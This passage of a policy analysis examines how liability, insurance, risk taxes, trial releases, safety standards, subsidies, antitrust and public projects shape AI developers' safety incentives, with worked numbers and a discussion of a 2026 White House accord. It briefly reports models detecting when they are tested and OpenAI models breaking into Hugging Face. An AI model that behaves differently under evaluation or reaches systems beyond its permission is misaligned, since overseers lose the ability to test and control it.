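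Influence on the law could matter most, because a rule that covers every developer reduces risk far more than one developer can. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. They wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. That same month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that recommended similar steps. The timing fits Amodei's account, though the White House may have had other reasons. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who fear that government limits on AI would mainly protect the companies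 already in the lead.

Even a slight influence on the law could outweigh the direct effect of slowing down. A common rule removes 69 percentage points of risk in Gan's main scenario. If Anthropic's delay made such a rule two percentage points more likely, the expected risk would fall by about 1.4 points, a larger reduction than the developer in that scenario achieves by arriving six weeks late. But if Anthropic visibly lost customers to faster rivals, other companies might conclude that they can't slow down without losing customers too.

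## Liability, taxes and safety standards

Governments can give every developer, even one that cares only about profit, a reason to pay for safety. They can make developers compensate victims, tax them for the risks they take, or forbid them to sell AGI that falls below a safety standard. In the running example, safety is worth 40 to society but only 1.92 to the developer, and these policies need to close that gap.

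### Liability

Liability raises b, the share of the loss that the developer bears in a catastrophe. The developer prefers safe AGI to unrestricted AGI if

c ≤ (p0 − p1)(a·B + b·D).

If safety costs 20, b·D must reach 230 for the right-hand side to be large enough, so the developer would have to bear 57.5% of the loss, up from 1%.

Even then, the developer would probably sell neither version, because it would expect to lose 5 on each. It receives only a fifth of B, so safe AGI brings in 19.6 on average before it pays for safety or damage. That doesn't cover a cost of 20, and more liability would increase the loss.

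Liability therefore produces safe AGI only when safety is fairly cheap. It works best at b = 45%, where unrestricted AGI just stops being profitable and the developer will pay up to 16 for safety. Under full liability, the developer owes 8 on average even for safe AGI, so it leaves the market if safety costs more than 11.6. The developer's choices would match society's only if it bore all of D and also received all of B.

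#### When the developer can't pay

These figures assume that the developer can pay what it owes. A *judgment-proof developer* has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it only in part. If its assets are worth 50, it can bear at most 12.5% of D, and its private return to safety is

0.08 × (20 + 50) = 5.6.

The developer's ceiling of 5.6 is almost three times the original 1.92, but only a seventh of society's 40. Courts could award far larger damages without changing the developer's ceiling. If D doubles to 800, society's ceiling rises to 72 and the developer's stays the same, so liability is weakest against the worst disasters.

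If a developer thinks the government would rescue it from financial ruin after a disaster, it has less reason to prevent one.

### Compulsory insurance

A government can require developers to carry liability insurance for more than their assets are worth. This helps victims, but it makes AGI safer only if the premium depends on how safe the system is.

Suppose the developer with assets of 50 has to buy cover for another 130 of damage. An insurer that knows the risks charges 13 for unrestricted AGI (10% of 130) and 2.6 for safe AGI. The developer now saves an extra 10.4 by making its system safe, so its private return rises from 5.6 to 16.

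If the insurer can't tell the two versions apart, it has to charge the same for both, and the insurance adds nothing to the return. If the policy also covers the developer's own 50, the return falls to 1.6, lower than before the government intervened. This is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

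According to Trout, insurance can help most when companies would otherwise be careless. He gives several reasons to expect carelessness from leading AI developers: they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, their safety research also benefits rivals, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Insurance could make the most difference for catastrophes that hurt people other than customers, because customers already punish many smaller failures.

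An insurer then has to be willing and able to make its customers safer. It can inspect them, charge more for dangerous behaviour, leave part of each loss uninsured, or refuse cover. Whether it does so depends on the kind of risk, customer and insurer, and on how many insurers are competing.

Trout proposes requiring only a few leading developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. A single insurer can't lose customers to a competitor that scrutinises them less. He would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it alone owns, since the risk would stay inside the same company. He also thinks insurance works best if victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless.

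He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without government action. The market may be moving the other way, since Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from companies' liability policies. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.)

The hardest part is setting the premium. Insurers have no past AGI catastrophes to learn from, so they would have to judge each system from tests and the developer's own evidence. METR tried something similar with Anthropic's risk report and found the evidence far from adequate. If specialists with unusual access can't rule out a severe hidden fault, an insurer will struggle to set the right discount for systems without one.

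Insurance can extend liability to much larger disasters, but not to the very worst. Insurers can run out of money too, and a developer-owned fund that might cover a disaster costing tens of billions of dollars could hardly cover one costing trillions. Insurers also have no financial reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

### Taxing the risk

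A government could instead collect the money before anything goes wrong. In the running example, it might set the tax at the average loss from each kind of release, which is 40 for unrestricted AGI and 8 for safe AGI. Collecting the tax does not depend on the developer surviving a disaster or on a court determining who caused it.

Developers and governments may also disagree about how dangerous a system is, a problem Guerreiro and colleagues study. In their model, a developer can sell an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a limited number of people first. Each person's use of the system may harm everyone else. The developer takes little or none of this harm into account and tends to expect less of it than the government does.

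#### Taxes after the harm

A tax equal to the harm that actually occurs works like full liability. In the model, it leads to the socially best choice if the developer and the government agree about the risk and the developer can pay the tax.

Liability fails when the developer is too optimistic. Suppose the developer in the running example faces full liability and has plenty of money, but believes that the risk is 1% without safety measures and 0.2% with them, each a tenth of the true figure. It then values the measures at 3.36 instead of 33.6. If they cost 5, it will sell unrestricted AGI and expect to make money. The developer may sincerely believe its estimates, and it will discover its mistake only after the catastrophe.

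#### Taxes before the harm

A tax on expected harm avoids much of this problem, because the government uses its own estimate. But the developer's beliefs still affect what it does. In the second stage of the model, after any trial, the right tax for each user is

N·E(s) + χ·(E(s) − E(d)).

N is the number of households, and E(s) and E(d) are the government's and the developer's estimates of the harm one user does to each household. χ measures how much of that harm falls on the developer itself. The first term charges the developer for the harm to everyone else. The second corrects for the developer underestimating its own losses, so a more optimistic developer should pay more.

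Before the trial, the tax also has to correct for the developer's optimism about what the trial will reveal. The government can't observe these beliefs, and it can't just ask, because a developer would pay less tax by pretending to be worried.

### Testing before release

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release its system to everyone or must try it on a limited number of people. After the trial, the regulator either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

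The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes for this policy to work, because a developer that expects to profit will sell to as many people as the regulator allows, however optimistic it is. In the model, the policy achieves the best possible result for society. It still works if developers can't pay for large damages, because the regulator blocks a dangerous release instead of charging for it later.

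The running example shows why a developer might not run the trial voluntarily. Suppose the risk from unrestricted AGI is equally likely to be 5% or 35%. The system is worth 75 to society at 5% and −75 at 35%, so releasing it without knowing the risk is worth nothing on average. If a trial reveals the risk and the regulator approves the system only if the risk is 5%, the average value to society rises to 37.5. The developer would still expect to earn 11.6 at a 35% risk, so it would release the system whatever the trial found and would gain nothing from the information.

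Some regulators already work this way. Britain's financial regulator began letting firms try new products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since copied it. The European Union's AI Act provides for similar trials. In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily ran a similar trial by giving selected users early access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the model's risks.

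In this model, a simple tax does worse than an approval rule only in setting the size of the trial, because a single tax rate leads optimistic developers to run larger trials than pessimistic ones do. Once the trial is over, the tax works as well as an approval rule, because the government can set it at zero for a good system and take all the revenue from a bad one.

The case for approval also depends on what developers can choose. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer decide how innovative its system would be, and found that testing and approval did not guarantee the best result. In the 2026 version, the developer does not make this choice. Real developers decide what to build, so a regulator that examines only finished systems could still receive ones that are more dangerous than society would want.

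Another assumption is that the regulator's beliefs are the right ones for judging welfare. If the regulator is instead mistaken, it will block useful systems or approve dangerous ones, and nothing in the policy corrects the error.

Trials may also be less informative for AGI than for a financial product. AI models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and a rare failure may never appear among a few thousand users. A sufficiently dangerous system could cause a catastrophe during the trial. Trials are most useful for dangers that appear early and on a small scale.

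### Minimum standards

A regulator can also require a given level of safety. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider, it can impose the requirement on either the agencies or the provider.

If the regulator requires each agency's finished chatbot to be safer than the agency would have chosen, accidents fall, and the provider never responds by collecting less safety data. But the agencies pay for the extra work, and some may stop using the chatbot if the requirement is too strict. A stricter rule can also lower Tsoy's measure of welfare when the agencies compete so hard that they overspend on safety.

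Until a requirement on the provider exceeds the agencies' own target, it mainly moves work from the agencies to the provider and doesn't make the finished chatbots safer. It can still save the industry money. In the earlier case, where bargaining led the provider to collect a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit, a regulator could raise the requirement to four times the provider's own choice, and total profit would keep rising up to that point. But the provider bears the cost, and an overly strict requirement drives it out of the market.

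Fines for accidents similarly lead companies to invest more in safety but also lower profits and may slow adoption. All of these results assume perfect enforcement and apply to everyday errors, not catastrophes.

#### Weak rules that backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. It finds that a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the finished product less safe.

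A minimum safety standard could make a product less safe. Suppose that without regulation, the creator would supply eight units of safety because it knows the other company would add very little. A rule then requires the finished product to have at least seven units. The creator can now do much less and leave the other company to make up the difference, so the product ends up with seven units instead of eight.

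Tsoy finds no such backfiring effect and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler assumptions about costs, competition and bargaining. Neither model has been tested against a real regulation, so the effect is unproven but still a risk to check for. Laufer and colleagues also find that stronger standards on both companies can leave both better off. Each company can then invest in safety knowing that the other has to do its part. This finding suggests regulating AGI developers as well as the businesses that use their systems.

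#### A standard that nobody can afford

The strictest standard in the running example is a ban on unrestricted AGI. The developer can then sell only safe AGI, which earns it 19.52 before the cost of safety. If safety costs 15, the developer builds safe AGI, and society gets 75 instead of 50.

If safety costs 30 and unrestricted AGI is banned, the developer sells nothing, because it would lose more than 10 by selling safe AGI. The ban then leaves society with no AGI, worth 0, when it was meant to replace unrestricted AGI, worth 50, with safe AGI, worth 60.

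| Policy | Highest cost at which the developer sells safe AGI | What it sells if safety costs more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.92 | Unrestricted AGI |
| Liability, with assets of 50 | 5.6 | Unrestricted AGI |
| Full liability, with unlimited assets | 11.6 | Nothing |
| Ban on unrestricted AGI | 19.52 | Nothing |

None of these policies would make the developer willing to pay close to 40, the most society should be willing to pay. They can make unrestricted AGI unprofitable, but they can't give the developer a larger share of B. Subsidies could cover the difference.

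A weaker standard may do better than one the developer can't afford. Suppose a cheaper set of measures costs 10 and lowers the risk from 10% to 6%. The developer would still earn 8.56, so it would comply, and society would get 60. The full measures, at a cost of 30, would also have given society 60, but no one would have been willing to sell them. But to find such a standard, the regulator has to know what safety costs and what the developer earns, and developers have a reason to exaggerate the cost.

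Having no AGI is also sometimes the right result. If p0 is 30%, unrestricted AGI is worth −50, so a ban makes society better off by 50 even if nothing replaces it. A strict standard is much easier to defend when unrestricted AGI is worse than no AGI.

### Safety rules in a race

A standard can make developers do more safety work without changing what they gain by reaching AGI first. Gan tests this in his race model by forcing all three developers to use more of their computing power for safety.

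| Computing power spent on safety | Computing power spent on capability by racing developers | Risk when they race | Risk when a common rule also sets their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Spending five times as much on safety lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, even though developers also move faster. If they kept to their original speed, the risk would be about 46% by Gan's formulas, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the reduction the spending would otherwise achieve.

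The developers speed up because safety research makes speed less dangerous. A racing developer will wait a month only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3%, and that threshold is the same whatever share of its computing power goes to safety. With more safety research under way, a month's delay at the old speed cuts the hazard by less than that, so the developers go faster.

At a safety share of 25%, the modeled developers put all their remaining computing power into capability and have none left for customers. Real developers need customers, so they would probably speed up less, and the risk would be between 46% and 54%.

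A rule on speed achieves far more, and once it is in place, the extra safety spending removes less than two further points. The difference is this large partly because Gan assumes a very dangerous race, in which the time gained for safety research is extremely valuable.

A safety standard can also slow development without setting an explicit speed limit. The AI Futures Project describes a system in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company is creating and the government sets a maximum. A company close to the maximum has to stop or slow down until it can show that the next step is safe. A limit on risk can therefore slow a race even when a requirement to spend more on safety might not. The group judges that its system would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%.

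### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though more recent White House statements list xAI as SpaceX. Each company promised internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of its board.

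The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
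| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to have independent board members check that it is complying |

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes one purpose of the controls, to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The promise addresses a real problem, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

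The accord is only a loose promise, though. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have to hire auditors by the end of the year, but Stan notes that the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. It also contains no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find.

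Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company can still develop as fast as it likes and gains as much as before from being first. The accord may still reduce risk if the audits lead companies to do more or better safety work. In his model, when safety research becomes more productive, developers go faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit to society.

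The accord says that making these steps law may make sense. That would add the missing penalties, but each company would still choose its own speed. The audits might be more useful as a basis for other policies, because insurers need independent evidence to set premiums and regulators need it to set a maximum risk. Auditors could also help companies notice when a rival speeds up, but only if they report on progress as well as safety and rivals can see the results.

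### Changing the race itself

Other policies target what makes developers hurry, such as their computing power, the number of rivals and the size of the prize.

#### Limits on computing power

A limit on computing power slows development less than it first appears to. In Gan's model, a developer that halves the computing power it uses for capability reaches the end of the race in 22 months instead of 18. It progresses more slowly at first but has more chips by the later stages.

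Developers can also offset much of a limit on computing power by moving chips from serving customers to capability research. Under Gan's formulas, if a government halved each developer's computing power, all three would devote 95% of the remainder to capability instead of 50%. The race would then take 18.3 months, barely longer than before. Real developers would lose revenue by diverting chips, so the limit would have more effect than the model implies. A limit on the computing power used for capability research would be harder to avoid, but also harder to check.

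If only a few firms are racing, such a limit could even make AGI more dangerous, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found.

#### Fewer developers

Mergers reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's main scenario, the risk falls from 75% with three developers to 53% with two. A single developer would have no rival to beat and would bear the full hazard of its own system, so it would choose the same pace as under a common rule. The risk would then be about 6%.

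But a single company would control an extremely powerful technology and could charge what it liked. It would also choose its pace of development to protect its profits rather than the public. A merger of American developers would not slow foreign developers, who might be only months behind.

#### Sharing the prize

Under a *windfall clause*, developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit they make from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020 to spread AI's benefits more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows that the clause could also make a race between developers safer.

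They add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A second number, w, measures how little the developers value the causes that receive it: at w = 0 the money is as good as their own profit, and at w = 1 it is worth nothing to them. Developers then behave as if enmity had fallen to

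e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ·w).

Losing matters less because the winner keeps less, and both winner and loser get some satisfaction from the donation.

Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities, and e and μ (the spread in capability) both equal 1. Without a clause, the risk of disaster is 67%. A clause that makes the winner give away half the prize lowers the risk to 45% when w is 0.2. Each developer's expected payoff more than doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36, because the added safety is worth more to them than the profit they give up.

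If the winner gives away the whole prize, neither has any reason to cut corners, and the risk falls to zero. Both still gain as long as w is below 0.83, so they don't have to be very generous. Joining helps most when the race is most dangerous.

The effect also appears in Gan's model, where the risk would fall from 75% to 49% if the winner gave away two-thirds of the prize.

The main difficulty is making the promise binding. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up profit alone. They also find that developers would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But a company that has just won control of the most valuable technology might be able to ignore the contract or obstruct the courts.

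When there is no race, the clause can also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful. In the running example, a developer that gives away half its income from AGI has less to lose in a catastrophe. If it places no value on the donations, its private return to safety falls from 1.92 to 1.12. The clause makes sense only if the pressure to be first does more harm than the prospect of profit does good.

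### Antitrust law

If developers agreed to slow down, they might break *antitrust law*, which bars competitors from making agreements that leave customers worse off. A pact to improve products more slowly can look like such an agreement.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them. They claim the companies agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed. They also cite the July statement signed by employees of several AI companies as earlier evidence. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

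The plaintiffs object to private agreements between competitors. They don't object if a company decides by itself to slow down for safety, or if companies ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The worry behind the lawsuit is reasonable, even though public statements of support fall well short of an agreement and the companies kept releasing models afterwards. The common rule in Gan's model is the pace that earns the developers the most money together. A cartel would choose the same pace, although it also makes a catastrophe far less likely. Gan leaves out prices and customers' demand, so we can't tell from his results whether subscribers would gain or lose overall.

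American law leaves some room for cooperation. For certain joint research and standard-setting, courts weigh the benefits against the damage to competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Gan argues for separating agreements about safety standards and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. The boundary is hard to draw when a company's pace of research determines what it can sell next year. Even the White House accord, which doesn't limit speed, may raise antitrust concerns because its signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards.

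Amodei recognised the problem in his September essay and wrote that it would help for the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Permission would remove the legal risk, but the companies would still have to keep to their agreement. In Gan's model, each developer gains by speeding up again once the others have slowed down, so a voluntary pact on speed would not last. A lasting pact would need someone to check each company's speed and penalise violations.

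## Public funding and public development of safe AGI

If safety costs 30 in the running example and the government bans unrestricted AGI, the developer sells nothing. A safe system would be worth 60 to society, but the developer would lose 10.48 on it, a loss that public funding can cover.

### A subsidy and a ban together

Suppose the government bans unrestricted AGI and pays the developer a little over 10.48 to sell safe AGI. The developer then makes a small profit, and society gets the 60. The subsidy doesn't reduce the 60, because it only moves money from taxpayers to the developer.

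Without the ban, the subsidy would have to be much larger. The developer can earn 17.6 from unrestricted AGI, so it would need 17.6 + 10.48 = 28.08 to switch to safe AGI, almost the whole cost of the safety measures.

| Policy | Developer's profit | Gain to everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 32.4 | 50 |
| Ban alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subsidy of 28.08 alone | 17.6 | 42.4 | 60 |
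| Ban and subsidy of 10.48 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The size of the subsidy matters because the taxes that fund it discourage some work and investment. If each unit of revenue costs the economy an extra 0.4, then without a ban the subsidy wastes 11.2, more than the 10 that society gains by switching to safe AGI. With a ban, it wastes only 4.2.

The government also has to know what safety costs. If the true cost is 15, the developer would obey the ban without a subsidy and earn 4.52, but it could claim that the cost is 30 and collect the subsidy anyway. Asking several developers to bid the smallest subsidy they would accept would limit this exaggeration, though only a few companies could bid credibly.

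### How safety money can pay for speed

A grant for safety work may not produce any extra safety. Suppose a developer plans to spend 5 on safety research and the government grants it another 5 for that research. The developer can use the grant for the work it had already planned and spend its own 5 on capability, and its accounts would still show that it had met every condition of the grant.

In Gan's race model, developers go faster when safety research becomes more productive, so even real progress in safety can speed up a race. A better subsidy would pay for a result, such as a system that passes outside tests, and come with a rule on how fast developers may go.

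When a funder pays for safety effort, it is difficult to verify that the effort is being made. As Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible the next year. Inspectors can count chips, and cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it is much harder to tell whether a training run is for safety or capability.

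### Research that rivals can use

Published safety research is a public good, because rivals can use it without paying. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue that companies and countries may therefore spend too little on safety, each hoping to benefit from what the others spend.

For example, suppose three developers each have the same stakes as the developer in the running example. A published method that costs 0.6 would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth 5 to society but only 0.24 to each developer, so none of them would pay for it alone. Together they would gain 0.72, so they could all profit by splitting the cost, as long as none of them held out in the hope that the other two would pay. If the method cost 2, they would not pay for it even together.

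Much safety work doesn't fit this description.

| Work | Can rivals use it? | Does it also raise capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Published tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Usually not much |
| Published methods for training on people's feedback | Yes | Yes, so developers already pay for them |
| Protecting one company's model weights from theft | No | No |
| Monitoring one company's AI agents | No | Sometimes, by making them more reliable |

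Research grants are best suited to the tests. Protecting model weights and monitoring agents also make the public safer, but each developer has to do this work on its own systems, so a grant to a university can't replace it. A standard, or a payment for meeting one, is more likely to work.

Safety research that also raises capability is the hardest to fund well. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures advance capability and others require advanced systems. Sharing the safety findings may then spread capabilities that a government would rather keep from others.

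For everyday failures, Tsoy shows that the effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. As long as the travel agencies in his model are adding their own safety data, subsidizing their chatbot provider mostly replaces work the agencies would have done themselves, while subsidizing the agencies makes the finished chatbots safer. By his formulas, if accidents fall with the square root of the data, paying half of the agencies' data costs would lead them to aim for 59% more data and cut avoidable accident costs by about a fifth.

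If the provider is already doing all the safety work, the subsidy should go to the provider instead. The government could recover part of the money by taxing the companies, since they also gain from a safer model. Tsoy's reasoning also applies to shared safety research on AGI, if developers benefit enough to pay the tax.

### What governments fund now

The Alignment Project, a fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute, comes closest to treating safety research as a public good. It opened in July 2025 and offered up to £1 million per project and £5 million in cloud computing credits (Tech.eu, *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*, 2025). The first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of at least £50,000 (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*).

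The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 grant applications from 42 countries, and about one in 13 succeeded. It says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

The fund also has private supporters. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business support it too. Developers will evidently help pay for some shared research, at least when the sums are small and a government organises the funding.

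In October 2026, Britain announced a larger package, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts at about £600 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists these items among others:

| Programme | New money |
|---|---|
| Detecting biological threats and developing countermeasures | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
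| Centre for finding software vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield, which uses AI agents for defence | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies | £60 million |

Only the institute's £120 million is mainly for testing AI systems and studying their risks. The biological and cyber programmes protect people against misuse even if developers neglect safety, so in the running example they would reduce D or p0 directly. The Sovereign AI Fund helps companies grow, which may well increase competition.

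Some of the largest contributions are computing power instead of cash. OpenAI and Anthropic are offering the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits. Nvidia has pledged $250 million of computing over five years to British AI safety researchers (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). Such gifts are harder to divert into a race because they go to researchers outside the leading developers.

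In June 2026, a US House committee advanced a bill that would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*). A month later, the government pledged $5 billion for using AI in scientific research, even as it expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is about 30 times the new money for Britain's institute, but its purpose is not to make AI safer.

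All of these safety programmes are tiny compared with the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify. They pay for research, testing and defences. None of them pays a leading developer to sell a safer system than it otherwise would, which is what the subsidy of 10.48 does.

### Changing the price of computing power

A government could also make computing power cheaper or more expensive. Jensen and colleagues study this with their model of the split between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, while a disaster harms everyone.

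If the developers are identical, a higher price makes AGI safer only if

θ > α/β,

where θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and α and β measure how much computing power helps with safety and performance. A higher price reduces spending on both. The result is safer if the drop in performance helps more than the drop in safety work hurts.

Suppose α and β are both one half, and a tax on AI chips leads developers to halve both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster then rise by 41% if θ is 2 and fall by 16% if θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for real systems, so it isn't clear whether the tax alone would make AGI safer. Jones ended his 2025 paper by asking whether such a tax should pay for safety research. Spending the revenue well could make the tax worthwhile even if higher chip prices do some harm.

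#### Which developer to subsidise

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster as low as the government likes. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and use its cheap computing power for safety. But a smaller subsidy can increase the risk, because it intensifies the race without ending it. The result assumes that the developer wants only to win. A developer that also values performance for its own sake will keep spending on it.

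A moderate subsidy may do more good if it goes to a developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve. Such a developer will be more careful, and the subsidy makes it more likely to win. A developer that thinks safety is easy will do little safety work and put most of the extra computing power into performance.

Subsidising the more cautious developer reliably improves safety only if the developers' beliefs are very different and only the winner can cause a disaster. If a losing developer's system is dangerous too, the less cautious developer remains a threat after losing, and may cut its precautions further to keep up. When the difference in beliefs is small, it can be safer to subsidise the less cautious developer, because it then feels less pressure to race and its more cautious rival gives up less safety in response.

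Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of values, but did not prove them mathematically. They also assumed that the government knows what each developer believes. In practice, every company would have a reason to say that safety is very expensive if that brought in a subsidy.

#### Later work

Later models extend these results but include no test on a real subsidy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can make AGI safer or more dangerous, but in their model the effect depends on how many firms are racing instead of on θ. Together, the two results suggest that a government should know both the number of serious competitors and the difficulty of safety before it subsidises computing power.

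In a paper on computing power, Gan asks whether a developer doing more safety work should take the computing power from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, they get less service, but capability advances on schedule. If it comes from capability research, AGI arrives later and safety researchers have more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will eventually free.

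In Gan's main scenario, customers should pay if at least 63.5% of a developer's computing power will serve them once the race is over. Below that share, taking computing power from capability research costs customers less for the same safety. The answer also depends on how much research the developer does now. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, cutting capability research costs customers less even if they could use all the chips this frees.

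In Gan's model, if customers gave up services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the race, and the safety work was concentrated early, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it started lower. Early work helps most because what researchers learn protects every later system. But the model has only one regulated developer, and its rivals appear only as a limit on how late it can be. With several developers racing, a subsidy would need a common rule to stop them from using the safer conditions to go faster.

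### A public developer

A government could build safe AGI itself instead of paying a company to do it. It wouldn't need to recover its costs from customers, so it could go ahead when safety costs 30. But if private companies kept selling unrestricted AGI, society would pay for the public project and still face most of the original risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can make society better off, though only "in some environments". According to UChicago Harris, such a developer could offer a safer route to AGI and also encourage private competitors to be more careful. A plausible reason competitors would take more care is that a company's own precautions matter more when its competitor is safe. If every other developer is reckless, one of them may cause a disaster that destroys the careful company anyway.

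Gans favours a global project run by governments, which could also ban unrestricted AGI instead of having to outcompete it.

The project would have to be global because countries also ignore losses that fall on others. Suppose a country's share of both the benefit of AGI and the loss in a catastrophe is 26%, which is America's share of the world economy according to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). Lowering the risk from 10% to 2% is then worth 10.4 to that country, compared with 40 to the world. Its government would pay for safety that costs 5 even if no other country contributed. Blomquist and colleagues call such countries a "privileged group". But if safety costs 30, countries that together hold at least three-quarters of the world's stake would have to share the cost.

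### Objections to public development

A public project could add another developer to the race. In Gan's model, adding a cautious developer does little good, but slowing down an existing one lowers the risk considerably. A government would therefore do better to take over an existing developer than to found a new one.

Other countries may also see a national project as a bid for dominance. Tan argues that countries can rationally race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that the gains are smaller than they look and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If that is right, a public project should show other governments that it is going slowly. Inspections would help at first, but Tan finds they can make the situation less stable in the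 final stage, when either side might break away and launch.

Government control could also give very few people enormous power. Bostrom points out that only a handful of leaders in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman didn't learn of it until he became president. AGI could automate much of the work of the police, the army and the intelligence services, so leaders would depend less on people who might refuse an order. A private company with the only AGI would be dangerous for similar reasons. Voters can at least remove a government, but that protection is weak if the project is secret or if the government's leaders can use AGI to stay in office.

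Governments may not be good enough at building AI. As of June 2025, Bostrom knew of no national government or international organisation running a project at the frontier. Governments can hire some of the right people. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI. But testing leading models, as the institute does, is much easier than building them. A government could also buy safe AGI from private companies, as the United States buys weapons from companies it tightly controls but doesn't own. A contract that paid enough would have the same effect as the subsidy.

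An international project with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to protect its model weights from theft. A closed national project could protect them more easily, but outsiders couldn't check its safety work. Rivals also couldn't see how fast it was moving, and Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. The project could keep its weights secret while letting inspectors see its safety evidence and its pace, but governments would still have to agree on inspectors they all trusted.

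### Private companies with many owners

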